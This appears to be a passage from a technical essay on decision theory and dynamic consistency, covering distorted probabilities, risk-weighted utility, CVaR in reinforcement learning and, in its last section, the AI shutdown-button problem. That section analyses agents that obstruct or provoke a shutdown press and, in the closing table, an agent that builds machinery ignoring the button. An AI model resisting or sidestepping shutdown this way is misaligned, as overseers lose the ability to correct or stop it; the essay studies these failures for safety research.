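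The method assumes that once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Tsakas compares this to the use of instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The method also assumes that she accepts the 50 per cent figure, which may be harder to defend because almost all of Hu's subjects seemed to doubt the figures they had heard. If she privately thought the chance of a placebo was 60 per cent, the same two answers would mean that she gave recovery a probability of only 5 per cent.

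An agent's designer may have evidence that economists lack. If the program computes probabilities and utilities separately, the designer can look up the probability of 0.2 and the multiplier of ¼. Asking the agent is less reliable. If it earns utility for accurate forecasts and the multiplier applies to that utility too, its best report is 0.059 rather than 0.2, for the same reason that the wife reports 90 per cent.

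### A multiplier that stays

Now suppose the agent sees a programmer walking towards the button in 90 per cent of the cases in which a press follows and in 10 per cent of the others. Without the multiplier, the weights after this signal are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a press and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no press. With the multiplier, the weight for a press drops to 0.045.

| | Before the signal | After the signal |
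|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability of a press | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Effective probability with k = ¼ | 0.059 | 0.36 |

Both rows follow Bayes' rule. The signal multiplies the odds of a press by 9 and the designer multiplies them by ¼. In either order, the odds go from ¼ to ¼ × 9 × ¼ = 9/16, or a probability of 0.36. As long as the multiplier stays in place, the agent conditionalises and carries out its plans, exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose prior for a press was 0.059.

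The prior can still be a bad one. The agent would accept about 0.06 for a ticket that pays 1 on a press, although the ticket is worth 0.2 on average. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023), in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, note that if there are objective probabilities, any distorted belief is open to some kind of Dutch book. Whether the sale is a mistake depends on what the multiplier stands for. If money really is worth less to the agent after a press, the price is fair.

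### A multiplier that disappears

The result changes if the designer removes the multiplier after the signal arrives. Suppose the agent can make its backup after seeing the programmer approach, and doing so reduces its utility by 4.

| | Expected loss with a backup | Expected loss without |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, with the multiplier | 4 | 3.6 |
| After the signal, multiplier removed | 4 | 6.9 |

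The agent plans not to pay, and then pays. The same conflict arises for any cost between 3.6 and 6.9. When planning, the agent regards the later payment as a mistake and would give up about 0.06 to prevent it. It is also vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book, because its price for a ticket on a press, given the signal, rises from 0.36 to 0.69.

The agent's choices fit two descriptions equally well. In one, it correctly updated its probability from 0.2 to 0.69, but its tastes changed, much as Ulysses' did. In the other, its tastes stayed the same, but its probability rose from 0.059 to 0.69 when Bayes' rule allowed only 0.36. The agent is dynamically inconsistent either way, but whether it violated conditionalisation depends on which numbers we count as its probabilities.

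Removing a multiplier creates a conflict only if the agent is still uncertain whether the button gets pressed. If the agent learns that someone has pressed it, the utilities in every state that remains possible have been multiplied by the same ¼. Restoring the full utilities then multiplies the value of every option by 4, which doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The ranking also stays the same if the agent learns that nobody will press the button.

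### Which distortions commute with conditioning

Multiplying by a constant is one of many ways to distort probabilities. Chambers and colleagues ask which distortions are coherent, meaning that distorting first and then conditioning on an event gives the same result as conditioning first and then distorting. They consider distortions that are continuous and that give a state zero probability only if it had zero probability already. If there are at least three states, the coherent ones are exactly those of the form

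new P(s) = w(s) · P(s)^α / Σ w(t) · P(t)^α

where the sum runs over all states t, each state has a fixed positive weight w, and α is a positive power. The multiplier is the case in which α is 1 and w is ¼ for a press and 1 otherwise.

These distortions are coherent because conditioning divides every surviving probability by P(E), and P(E)^α then cancels. To prove the converse, suppose the agent learns that the state is either s or t. Only the ratio of their probabilities is left, so the distorted ratio can depend only on the original ratio. The next step needs a third state r, because it uses the fact that the ratio of s to r is the ratio of s to t times the ratio of t to r. The distorted ratios must multiply in the same way, and the only continuous functions that allow this are powers with a constant factor.

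The same formula characterises dynamic consistency for an agent that maximises expected utility with its distorted probabilities. Chambers and colleagues state this result without proof, but it follows quickly because the agent's plans within E agree with its later choices only if the ratios of its weights within E stay the same. Weights that depend on how good an outcome is compared with the others don't fit the formula.

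So far the news has only ruled out states. A signal such as the approaching programmer leaves both a press and no press possible, and with powers other than 1, the result can then depend on whether the agent updates before or after applying the power. Suppose the agent takes the square root of every probability and rescales, which changes the odds of a press from 1:4 to 1:2. If it then updates on the signal, which multiplies the odds by 9, it reaches 9:2, or a probability of 0.82. If it updates first, it gets 9:4, and taking the square root gives 3:2, or a probability of 0.6.

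The agent could make the two orders agree by also taking the square root of the signal's likelihoods, which reduces the factor of 9 to 3. Chambers and colleagues prove that the powers for states and signals must be equal. However, the distorted likelihoods √0.9 and √0.1 sum to about 1.26, so they are no longer probabilities. If they must be probabilities, the power has to be 1, which leaves the likelihoods unchanged.

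One can also treat each combination of state and signal as a separate state and apply the square root to its probability. The order then doesn't matter, but the weight of a press depends on how finely one describes it. If the agent distinguishes left-hand from right-hand presses and gives each a probability of 0.1, its distorted probability of a press rises from 0.33 to 0.41. Chambers and colleagues require the distorted probabilities of states to depend only on the original probabilities of those states, which rules out everything except fixed weights. Someone who wants to change an agent's probabilities and still have it respond consistently to noisy evidence therefore has little choice but to use fixed weights.

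### A multiplier of zero

Their theorem doesn't cover k = 0, because it excludes distortions that reduce a positive probability to zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use this case to produce what they call effective disbelief, in which the agent behaves as if an event Z could never happen while its stated probability for Z stays positive.

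Changing an agent's utilities can affect its choices in the same way as changing its probabilities. For example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that thinks heads is possible but receives the same fixed reward on heads whatever it bets, because the bet only makes a difference to it if the coin lands tails.

Their Theorem 13 generalises this to an agent that chooses a policy π, or rule for acting, and whose reward R depends on the whole history of its actions and observations. An agent that maximises R while acting as if Z were impossible behaves the same way as one that keeps its ordinary probabilities and maximises a modified reward, equal to R if Z doesn't happen and to a constant c if it does. The theorem requires Z to be unriggable, meaning that at every point in the history the probability of Z is the same whatever policy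 the agent follows.

The proof compares two sums. Let S(π) be the sum, over all histories in which Z doesn't happen, of the probability of the history under π times its reward R. The disbelieving agent removes Z and rescales what is left, so it values the policy at

V₁(π) = S(π) / P(not Z)

The agent with the modified reward counts the same histories without rescaling, and adds c for the rest:

V₂(π) = c · P(Z) + S(π) = c · P(Z) + P(not Z) · V₁(π)

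Because Z is unriggable, P(Z) and P(not Z) are the same for every policy. V₂ is therefore V₁ multiplied by the positive constant P(not Z), plus the constant c · P(Z), so any policy that maximises one also maximises the other. If the agent could influence Z, the term c · P(Z) would give it a reason to do so whenever c was better or worse than what it could otherwise expect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to a robot at a concert venue. The robot is meant to give wristbands to guests it judges to be adults, and later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates their age two times out of three. For 1 per cent of guests, chosen at random, a human checks the guest's identity card, corrects any mistake, and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. The robot could also ask for the card itself, but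 would lose 1 for doing so. An ordinary reward maximiser gives everyone a wristband, because its expected reward is then 0.99 per guest, compared with just under 0.5 if it goes by appearance.

Now let Z be "no human checks this guest" and set the reward to zero whenever Z happens. The robot then acts as if a human will check every guest. For a guest who looks adult, handing over a wristband is worth ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ and refusing is worth 0. For a guest who looks too young, handing one over is worth −⅓ and refusing is again worth 0. So the robot gives wristbands, and later drinks, only to guests it believes to be adults, even though humans still check only one guest in a hundred.

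If Z happens and the agent finds out, the modified reward is c whatever it does next, so it has no preference between its options. It is still dynamically consistent, because it was already indifferent between plans that differed only after Z. But this indifference makes it useless in that situation. For example, an agent that disbelieves in the shutdown button in this way has no reason to shut down when someone presses it, so a designer who wants it to obey must restore its utilities after the press.

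The timing of the restoration matters even more with k = 0 than it did with k = ¼. Restoring the utilities once the press is certain falls under the usual exception for null events, and a small positive multiplier makes that exception unnecessary. If k is 1/1000, the effective probability of a press is only about 0.00025, but the agent already slightly prefers the plan that shuts down after one. Restoring the utilities when the programmer is merely walking towards the button is worse, because the agent plans to spend nothing on a backup when k = 0 but will spend up to 6.9 after the signal. The usual exception doesn't cover this change of plan, since the programmer sometimes approaches without pressing the button and the signal therefore has positive weight.

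A designer could also use a conditional probability system, which already contains probabilities for use after a null event. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) describes such a system by giving each event a positive weight and a rank, and counting only the highest-ranked events that are still possible. If the presses rank below everything else, they have no influence until the agent knows that one has occurred.

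## Weighting probabilities by rank or by size

In the theorem by Chambers and colleagues, a state's weight can depend on the state and its probability, but not on how good its outcome is compared with the others. Many people seem to make this comparison when they weight outcomes, giving up a good deal of expected gain to be sure of avoiding the worst result. Agents who weight outcomes this way can abandon their plans even if they follow Bayes' rule and keep their utilities fixed.

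### Decision weights that depend on rank

The economist John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility in 1982 to describe such choices. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of the same form, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), as an account of rational choice. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, set out the formula. If the possible utilities run from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, then

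REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(uᵢ or better)) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. The agent is certain of getting at least u₁. Each further step up counts in proportion to the chance of getting at least that far, after the risk function r has adjusted that chance. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin toss between utilities 0 and 1 scores only ¼, so the agent is risk-averse. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) gives the square root as an example of a risk-seeking function, under which the same toss scores about 0.71.

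The decision weight of an outcome is r(P(this outcome or better)) − r(P(something better)). Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that this weight depends on both the outcome's probability and the probability of getting something strictly better. With r(p) = p², an outcome with probability ½ has weight ¼ if it is the better of two and ¾ if it is the worse.

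Tversky and Wakker (1995) studied weighting functions in which an event matters more when it makes an outcome possible or certain than when it only makes the outcome more likely. The function p² has this effect for certainty but not for possibility. Raising a chance from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.0021.

### The Allais tree

That difference explains a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.5, and let r(p) = p².

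| Option | 89% | 10% | 1% | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safe) | $1m | $1m | $1m | 1 | 1 |
| B (risky) | $1m | $5m | 0 | 1.04 | 0.985 |
| D (safe) | 0 | $1m | $1m | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| C (risky) | 0 | $5m | 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

In both pairs, the risky option adds a 10 per cent chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million, which raises its value by 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.005. It also adds an extra 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. This lowers its value by 0.0199 if the agent would otherwise have been certain of a million, but by only 0.0021 if the agent would probably have got nothing anyway. The agent therefore prefers A to B and C to D, as Allais's subjects do. An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities chooses the risky option in both pairs.

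The same options can be presented as a decision tree. With probability 0.89 the agent gets $1 million. Otherwise it chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. A plan to take the sure million is equivalent to option A, and a plan to gamble is equivalent to option B, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10.

| | Take the million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.985 |
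| At the choice | 1 | (10/11)² × 1.5 = 1.24 |

The agent plans to take the million, and then gambles. It has conditionalised correctly, its utilities are the same, and it has ignored the closed branch, as tree consequentialism requires. But the ratio of its decision weights inside the branch has changed. When the agent evaluated the plan to gamble, winning nothing had about twice the weight of winning $5 million (0.0199 against 0.01), because a large block of runs paying $1 million lay between them in the ranking. Once that block is gone, winning nothing has about a fifth of the weight (0.17 against 0.83).

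The sure-thing principle is the premise that fails. Options A and B agree in the 89 per cent column, as do C and D, and the two pairs are identical everywhere else, so the principle requires the agent to rank both pairs the same way. If the 89 per cent branch pays nothing, the agent plans to gamble and does so. At the later choice it faces the same two options whatever that branch pays, so if it ignores the closed branch it must choose the same option in both trees. That choice can match only one of its two plans.

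A review of Buchak's book, also titled *Risk and Rationality*, lists three responses to Allais: reject expected utility, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Someone who redescribes them might say that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain million. This can reconcile the preferences with expected utility when the agent chooses among all the options at once. But in both versions of the tree, the later choice offers a certain million, so this regret can't explain why the two plans differ.

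### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that the conflict in the Allais tree is unavoidable for any agent that departs from expected utility in this way. Ghirardato started from an agent's preferences among acts. Hammond started from what an agent would choose in decision trees, and made three assumptions:

1. The agent has some way of choosing in every finite tree.
2. At a later point in a tree, it chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole tree.
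3. If two trees make the same overall lotteries available, it ends up with the same lotteries in both.

These imply that the agent's choices reveal a consistent ranking of lotteries that satisfies the independence axiom, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with known probabilities. If the choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility.

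Suppose the agent prefers a lottery X to a lottery Y, and faces a decision tree in which it gets a lottery Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between X and Y. By the second assumption, it chooses X if it reaches that choice, so its overall lottery is X with probability p and Z otherwise. By the third, it must also choose this mixture over the same mixture of Y and Z when offered both at the outset, with no later choice. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one therefore never reverses a preference, as independence requires.

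In the Allais tree, X is the gamble, Y and Z are both a certain million, and p is 0.11. The REU agent prefers X to Y but prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X, so it must violate one of the assumptions. The economist Mark Machina would give up the second assumption and let the closed branch influence the later choice.

An agent can instead give up the third assumption by folding back. It gives the later choice its risk-weighted value of 1.24, then evaluates a lottery that yields 1 with probability 0.89 and 1.24 with probability 0.11. This lottery scores 1 + 0.11² × 0.24 = 1.003, which is more than 1, so the agent plans to gamble and does so. Its plan is now consistent, but the same lottery, option B, scores 0.985 if a single draw settles everything and 1.003 if the agent learns the result in two stages.

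The step in the proof assumes that p is positive. If p is zero, both mixtures are Z, so choosing between them reveals nothing about X and Y. Null events left the same gap in the derivation of Bayes' rule. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond admits that his earlier work could not deal with such events satisfactorily. He introduces probabilities that can be positive but smaller than any ordinary fraction, and shows that independence still follows. With some further assumptions, the agent maximises expected utility lexicographically, so infinitely unlikely events can break ties but never outweigh ordinary ones. He returned to the argument in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), still assuming that the agent may face any finite tree. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, because an agent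 that never meets a tree like Allais's may never reveal the conflict.

### How finely to describe the outcomes

Thoma and Weisberg doubt that REU even explains the Allais choices. Their objection starts from the fact that merging outcomes changes the score. A gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 scores (⅔)² + (⅓)² = 5/9. The two lower outcomes, taken as a gamble of their own, are worth ¼. If we replace them with a single outcome of that value, the score drops to ¼ + (⅓)² × 1¾ = 4/9. Merging outcomes in this way is the same as folding back, and it doesn't change the score in expected utility theory.

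Buchak accepts this and applies her theory only to final outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about. But then no option is safe, since someone who has just received a million dollars can still fall ill or lose the money. Thoma and Weisberg represent the rest of life by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², option B now scores 0.900 and option A scores 0.887, while C still beats D. The agent chooses the riskier option in both pairs, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

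They tried exponents from 1 to 10 in place of 2, and none restored the Allais pattern. A standard deviation of 0.1 restores it if the exponent is 2.05 or slightly higher. But the agent must then be practically certain that it won't suffer misfortunes as bad as losing a million dollars, which they find implausible. They also consider p² already extreme. If utility is proportional to money, an agent with this risk function turns down an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100.

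Thoma and Weisberg quote a possible reply from Edward McClennen, who holds that an agent must stop describing the future somewhere and may treat the rest as a black box. If the agent may stop at the million, option A is safe again. Buchak responds to their criticism in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). The objection matters for whether REU describes ordinary people, but it doesn't remove the conflict between plans and later choices. Any risk function other than r(p) = p violates independence for some lotteries, so an agent that keeps to its plan in the Allais tree will still abandon its plan in another tree.

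### Ignoring small probabilities

Agents can also weight probabilities by size. The usual reason is that, under expected utility theory, tiny chances of enormous payoffs can determine which option is best. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives the example of Pascal's Mugging, taken from Nick Bostrom, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is no limit to the agent's utilities, he can always promise enough to give paying him the higher expected utility.

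Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that an agent should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities involved. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists some proposed thresholds. In the eighteenth century, Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion.

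The agent that disregarded a 4 per cent chance of a blue ball followed a rule like this, with a threshold of 0.05. A more extreme case is a tree with the structure of one of Kosonen's examples. With probability 0.8, the agent gains 1. Otherwise it chooses between gaining nothing and taking a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.2.

| | Take nothing | Gamble |
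|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| At the choice | 0 | −199.2 |

As with the blue ball, the probability of the loss is below the threshold when the agent plans (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) and above it when it chooses (0.2), so the agent plans to gamble and then refuses. It would make the same plan if the loss were a million times greater.

Suppose the agent foresees that it will refuse to gamble at the later choice, and so expects only 0.8 from the tree. Someone offers, for a fee of 0.1, to swap the tree for a contract that gambles on the agent's behalf. The agent accepts, because 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864 is more than 0.8. Whatever the outcome, it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had refused the offer and gambled at the later choice. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that this kind of exploitation makes discounting small probabilities less plausible.

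The agent pays the fee and, worse, has bound itself to a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a maximum gain of 1. An agent that kept to its original plan would avoid the fee but face the same gamble, and Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends that. She admits that a defender could accuse her of begging the question, because calling the commitment irrational may just amount to rejecting the agent's initial preference.

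A lower threshold makes such reversals rarer but doesn't rule them out. An agent with Monton's threshold ignores a disaster that happens only if a coin lands heads 51 times in a row, because its probability is about 1 in 2.25 quadrillion. After the first head, the probability rises to about 1 in 1.13 quadrillion, and the agent has to take the disaster into account. Conditionalising raises the probabilities of whatever remains possible, so it can eventually lift one of them over any threshold.

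The rule must also specify what it counts as a possibility. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. It is clearly worth playing, but each result is improbable enough to ignore, so nothing is left to evaluate. Kosonen examines several versions of the rule that avoid this problem. In one, tail discounting, the agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share t at each end.

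Tail discounting is in effect rank-dependent utility with an unusual risk function, which stays at 0 until p reaches t, rises linearly, and stays at 1 from p = 1 − t. It has no trouble with Pruss's lottery, but it leads to the same reversal in the tree above. With t = 0.05, the gamble scores 1 in planning, because the loss lies entirely in the worst 5 per cent, which is ignored. Taking nothing scores 0.83. At the choice, only a quarter of the loss's probability lies in the worst 5 per cent, and the rest brings the gamble's score down to about −166.

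Kosonen raises a separate problem about continuity. If a probability of exactly t counts and anything lower doesn't, the agent will pay a fixed price to raise the chance of a prize from just below t to t, however small the increase. She finds this less worrying than the other exploitation, since the agent at least gets a slightly better chance of the prize for its money.

### The worst tenth of all runs

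In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its return is the total reward from one run. An agent that maximises the average return may accept rare disasters. To prevent this, researchers often have the agent maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes as the expected value of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For α = 0.1, CVaR is the average return over the worst tenth of runs.

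This is also a rank-dependent score. Its risk function is 0 up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1, so outcomes above the worst fraction α get no weight.

Suppose a delivery robot finds the road clear with probability 0.9, in which case its return is 20. Otherwise the road is blocked, and the robot must choose between a detour, which yields 4, and a shortcut, which yields 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Its designer sets α to 0.1.

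| | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR before setting out | 4 | 8 |
| CVaR at the blocked road | 4 | 0 |

Before the robot sets out, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those with a blocked road. The shortcut's average return in these runs is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot plans to take it. At the blocked road, the robot considers the worst tenth of the runs that remain possible. The shortcut yields nothing in all of these, so the robot takes the detour. The Allais agent switched in the opposite direction, from a safe plan to a gamble.

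To carry out its plan, the robot would have to change its α to 1 at the blocked road, which means caring only about the average. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) writes the current level as the initial α multiplied by a factor that reflects how the run has gone so far, and here the factor is 10. According to *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), Godin showed in 2016 that maximising CVaR over a whole run is consistent with using a suitable series of changing levels, up to technical conditions. But those levels are hard to work out. The 2026 paper, which trains agents to hedge financial risks, therefore treats the whole-run objective as a commitment the agent makes at the start.

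The paper trains its committed agent with a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which also shows where the robot's inconsistency comes from. For a return Z, the formula is

CVaR(Z) = max over q of [ q − E(max(q − Z, 0)) / α ]

The number q is a target, and the agent loses utility in proportion to any shortfall in its return. For the robot's plan to take the shortcut, a target of 10 is optimal and gives 10 − (0.02 × 10)/0.1 = 8. If the robot keeps this target at the blocked road, it expects a shortfall of 2 from the shortcut and 6 from the detour, so it takes the shortcut as planned. With a fixed q, the robot maximises expected utility. It abandons its plan only if it recalculates q when it finds the road blocked.

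A practical drawback of keeping the target is that, in a longer run, the robot has to remember how much reward it has already collected to know how far it is from q. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) makes the general point that the best policy for a whole-run risk measure may depend on the agent's history as well as its current situation.

### Measuring risk stage by stage

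A nested risk measure avoids the conflict by folding back. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains, it starts at the end of the run and, at each stage, applies a one-step risk measure to the value computed for the next stage. At the blocked road, the detour is worth 4 and the shortcut 0, so the robot will take the detour. Before setting out, it therefore faces a 10 per cent chance of 4 and a 90 per cent chance of 20. The CVaR of this is 4, compared with 0 for a plan to take the shortcut. The robot plans to take the detour if the road is blocked, and it follows that plan when it gets there.

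This robot is consistent but much more cautious. With the nested measure, it evaluates the shortcut by the worst tenth of the worst tenth, which is the worst 1 per cent of all runs. Each further stage at which something can go wrong may reduce this fraction again. *Ergodic Risk Measures* notes that nested measures are typically hard to interpret, whereas measures that evaluate risk at a single fixed time, such as the end of a run, appeal mainly because they are easy to interpret.

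The nested measure also violates Hammond's third assumption. If the robot had to fix its route before setting out, applying CVaR once to the whole run would rank the shortcut above the detour, 8 to 4. When it chooses in two stages, it takes the detour, although the same overall lotteries are available. Its caution therefore depends on how the designer divides the run into stages, much as Buchak's scores depend on how finely one describes the outcomes.

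Not every measure of risk has this problem. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, which trains language models on people's preferences between answers, uses nested versions of both CVaR and the entropic risk measure. The entropic measure of a return Z is

−(1/β) · log E(exp(−βZ))

for some β above zero. It gives the same score whether one applies it to the whole run at once or stage by stage, because it amounts to expected utility with an exponential utility function. An agent can thus be averse to risk and still carry out its plans, as long as the aversion comes from its utilities rather than its decision weights.

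Nesting alone does not guarantee consistency either. *Beyond CVaR* points out that if several policies are optimal under nested CVaR, some of them may not be time-consistent. For example, suppose the robot breaks down with probability 0.2 and gets nothing, and otherwise chooses between parcels worth 10 and 20. The worst tenth of runs are all breakdowns, so the 80 per cent chance of reaching the parcels is treated as a null event. Both plans score 0, and a plan to take the smaller parcel counts as optimal, but the robot will reject that plan as soon as it sees the parcels. The designer can avoid this by computing the policy by folding back, which selects the larger parcel at the later stage.

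*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time-consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is optimal given what has happened so far. It starts with a policy that no other policy uniformly improves on, then constructs risk measures for each stage that make that policy time-consistent. The robot's plan to take the shortcut is time-consistent in this sense if the robot uses CVaR before setting out and a simple average at the blocked road. A designer who can freely choose the later risk measures can therefore make almost any sensible policy time-consistent, so calling an agent time-consistent means little without specifying which measure it will use at each stage.

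## Agents made indifferent to a shutdown button

The agents in the last section kept their utilities fixed and weighted probabilities unevenly. A designer can instead leave the probabilities alone and add a compensating term to the utilities, as Soares and colleagues propose for the shutdown problem. An agent with this term maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense, but it chooses its first action as though nobody will press the button.

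### Why a fixed reward fails

In the three-step model, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, which may or may not be a press of the button, and then takes a second action a₂. The agent has a probability for each observation given each first action, and its utility U(a₁, o, a₂) depends on the whole sequence. The simplest U equals U_N if there is no press and gives a fixed reward R for shutting down if there is one.

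Theorems 1 and 2 generalise the behaviour we saw earlier, where an agent obstructed its button when R was low and provoked a press when R was high. Suppose an action costs normal utility. If it makes a press less likely, the agent takes it whenever R is below some threshold, and if it makes a press more likely, the agent takes it whenever R is above some threshold.

In the earlier example, leaving the button alone scores 5 + 0.5R, obstructing it scores 8.1 + 0.1R, and provoking a press scores 0.9 + 0.9R. The agent therefore obstructs if R is below 7.75 and provokes if R is above 10.25. The safe range between these values narrows as the penalty for tampering falls. If the penalty is 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025. If there is no penalty, only R = 10, the value of normal operation, removes the incentive to tamper.

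Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent not provoke a press of its shutdown button, since it may not be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe.

### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues adapt a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, in which the reward for shutting down depends on the first action:

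U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂)  if there is no press

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁)  if there is a press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown utility function U_S. Both expectations are defined only if, after every first action, the probability of a press is strictly between zero and one.

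The designer can calculate f even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. The value f(a₁) is the same for every second action, so it can't affect which second action is best. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever maximises U_S, and f follows from that. This argument also proves Theorem 3, which states that an agent that observes a press acts like a U_S-maximiser.

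Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Write v_N(a₁) for E[U_N | no press; a₁], the normal utility the agent expects from a₁ if there is no press. The theorem states that the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher v_N. To prove it, take the two cases separately. Without a press, the agent expects v_N(a₁) by definition. With one, it expects

E[U_S | press; a₁] + v_N(a₁) − E[U_S | press; a₁] = v_N(a₁)

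The agent expects the same utility in both cases, so the probability of a press doesn't affect its expected utility. In the fixed-reward example, the three scores are now the same as when the press had a decision weight of zero, so the agent leaves the button alone whatever R is. The agent won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press.

Theorem 5 follows at once. In choosing a₁, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain the button will not be pressed. If the button is not pressed, the agent also chooses a₂ like a U_N-maximiser, because U then equals U_N.

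In a longer run, the agent needs a separate compensating term for every partial history. The corrective rewards used when someone replaces an agent's reward function follow the same idea. How the designer handles these terms over time affects dynamic consistency. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a survey of proposals for the shutdown problem, describes a dilemma.

Suppose the designer recalculates the compensation during the run, and the agent always applies the current value to its whole future. At the start, normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, so the compensation is 10. After a setback, normal operation is worth only 4, so the compensation falls to 4. At the start, the agent would like its later self to provoke a button press after any setback, because with a compensation of 10 this yields 10 instead of 4. But its later self will apply a compensation of 4 and see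 no gain in a press. The agent is therefore dynamically inconsistent and has a reason to bind itself in advance.

Alternatively, the designer can write all the future recalculations into the utility function from the start, as in the function f from the three-step model. The agent is then consistent, but it no longer has an incentive to avoid losing utility after a press, because the compensation rises to offset any loss.

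### A gamble on the button

Suppose the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed, and the agent cannot change that chance. Normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. Someone offers the agent a gamble that gains 1 if the button is not pressed and loses 100 if it is, and both U_N and U_S include these amounts in full. The gamble loses 49.5 on average.

| | No press | Press, before compensation | Compensation f | Press, after compensation |
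|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Accept | 11 | −100 | 111 | 11 |

The agent accepts. It would accept even if the loss were a million, since f would grow by the same amount.

The agent has done nothing inconsistent by the standard of its composite utility U. U is a fixed function of the whole sequence, and the agent maximises the expected value of U using unmodified probabilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule. It also doesn't regret the gamble after a press, because U is still higher for having accepted (11) than for having refused (10).

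If we judge by U_N and the agent's stated probability of 50 per cent, however, the agent has knowingly accepted an expected loss of 49.5. Its attitude to the loss also changes after a press. Beforehand, the agent wouldn't pay 0.01 for a clause that lets it cancel the gamble after a press, although an ordinary maximiser with these probabilities would pay up to 50. Once the button has been pressed, the agent would pay almost 100 to cancel, because it is now choosing by U_S and its compensation is already settled. Someone who didn't know about the compensation would conclude that the agent had given the press a weight of zero and then changed its mind.

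The press is therefore a null event for the agent's choice of first action, whatever probability the agent reports for it, but not for its plans about the second action. Suppose that U_S assigns −5 to ignoring the button. The compensation stays at 10, because it depends only on the first action, so a plan to ignore a press scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5 + 10) = 7.5, while a plan to shut down if the button is pressed scores 10. The agent therefore prefers the shutdown plan even before the press happens. In this respect compensation is better than effective disbelief, which leaves the agent indifferent between the two plans.

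This indifference also leads the agent to make bad decisions about everything else that depends on whether the button is pressed. Thorstad objects more generally that the technical solutions developed for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on an AI system's performance.

### Successors that ignore the button

An agent can use its first action to build other machines. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely halts the machinery after someone presses the button, but this takes slightly more effort.

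| | No press (U_N) | Press (U_S) | Compensation f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery obeys the button | 9.999 | 0 | 9.999 | 9.999 |
| Machinery ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

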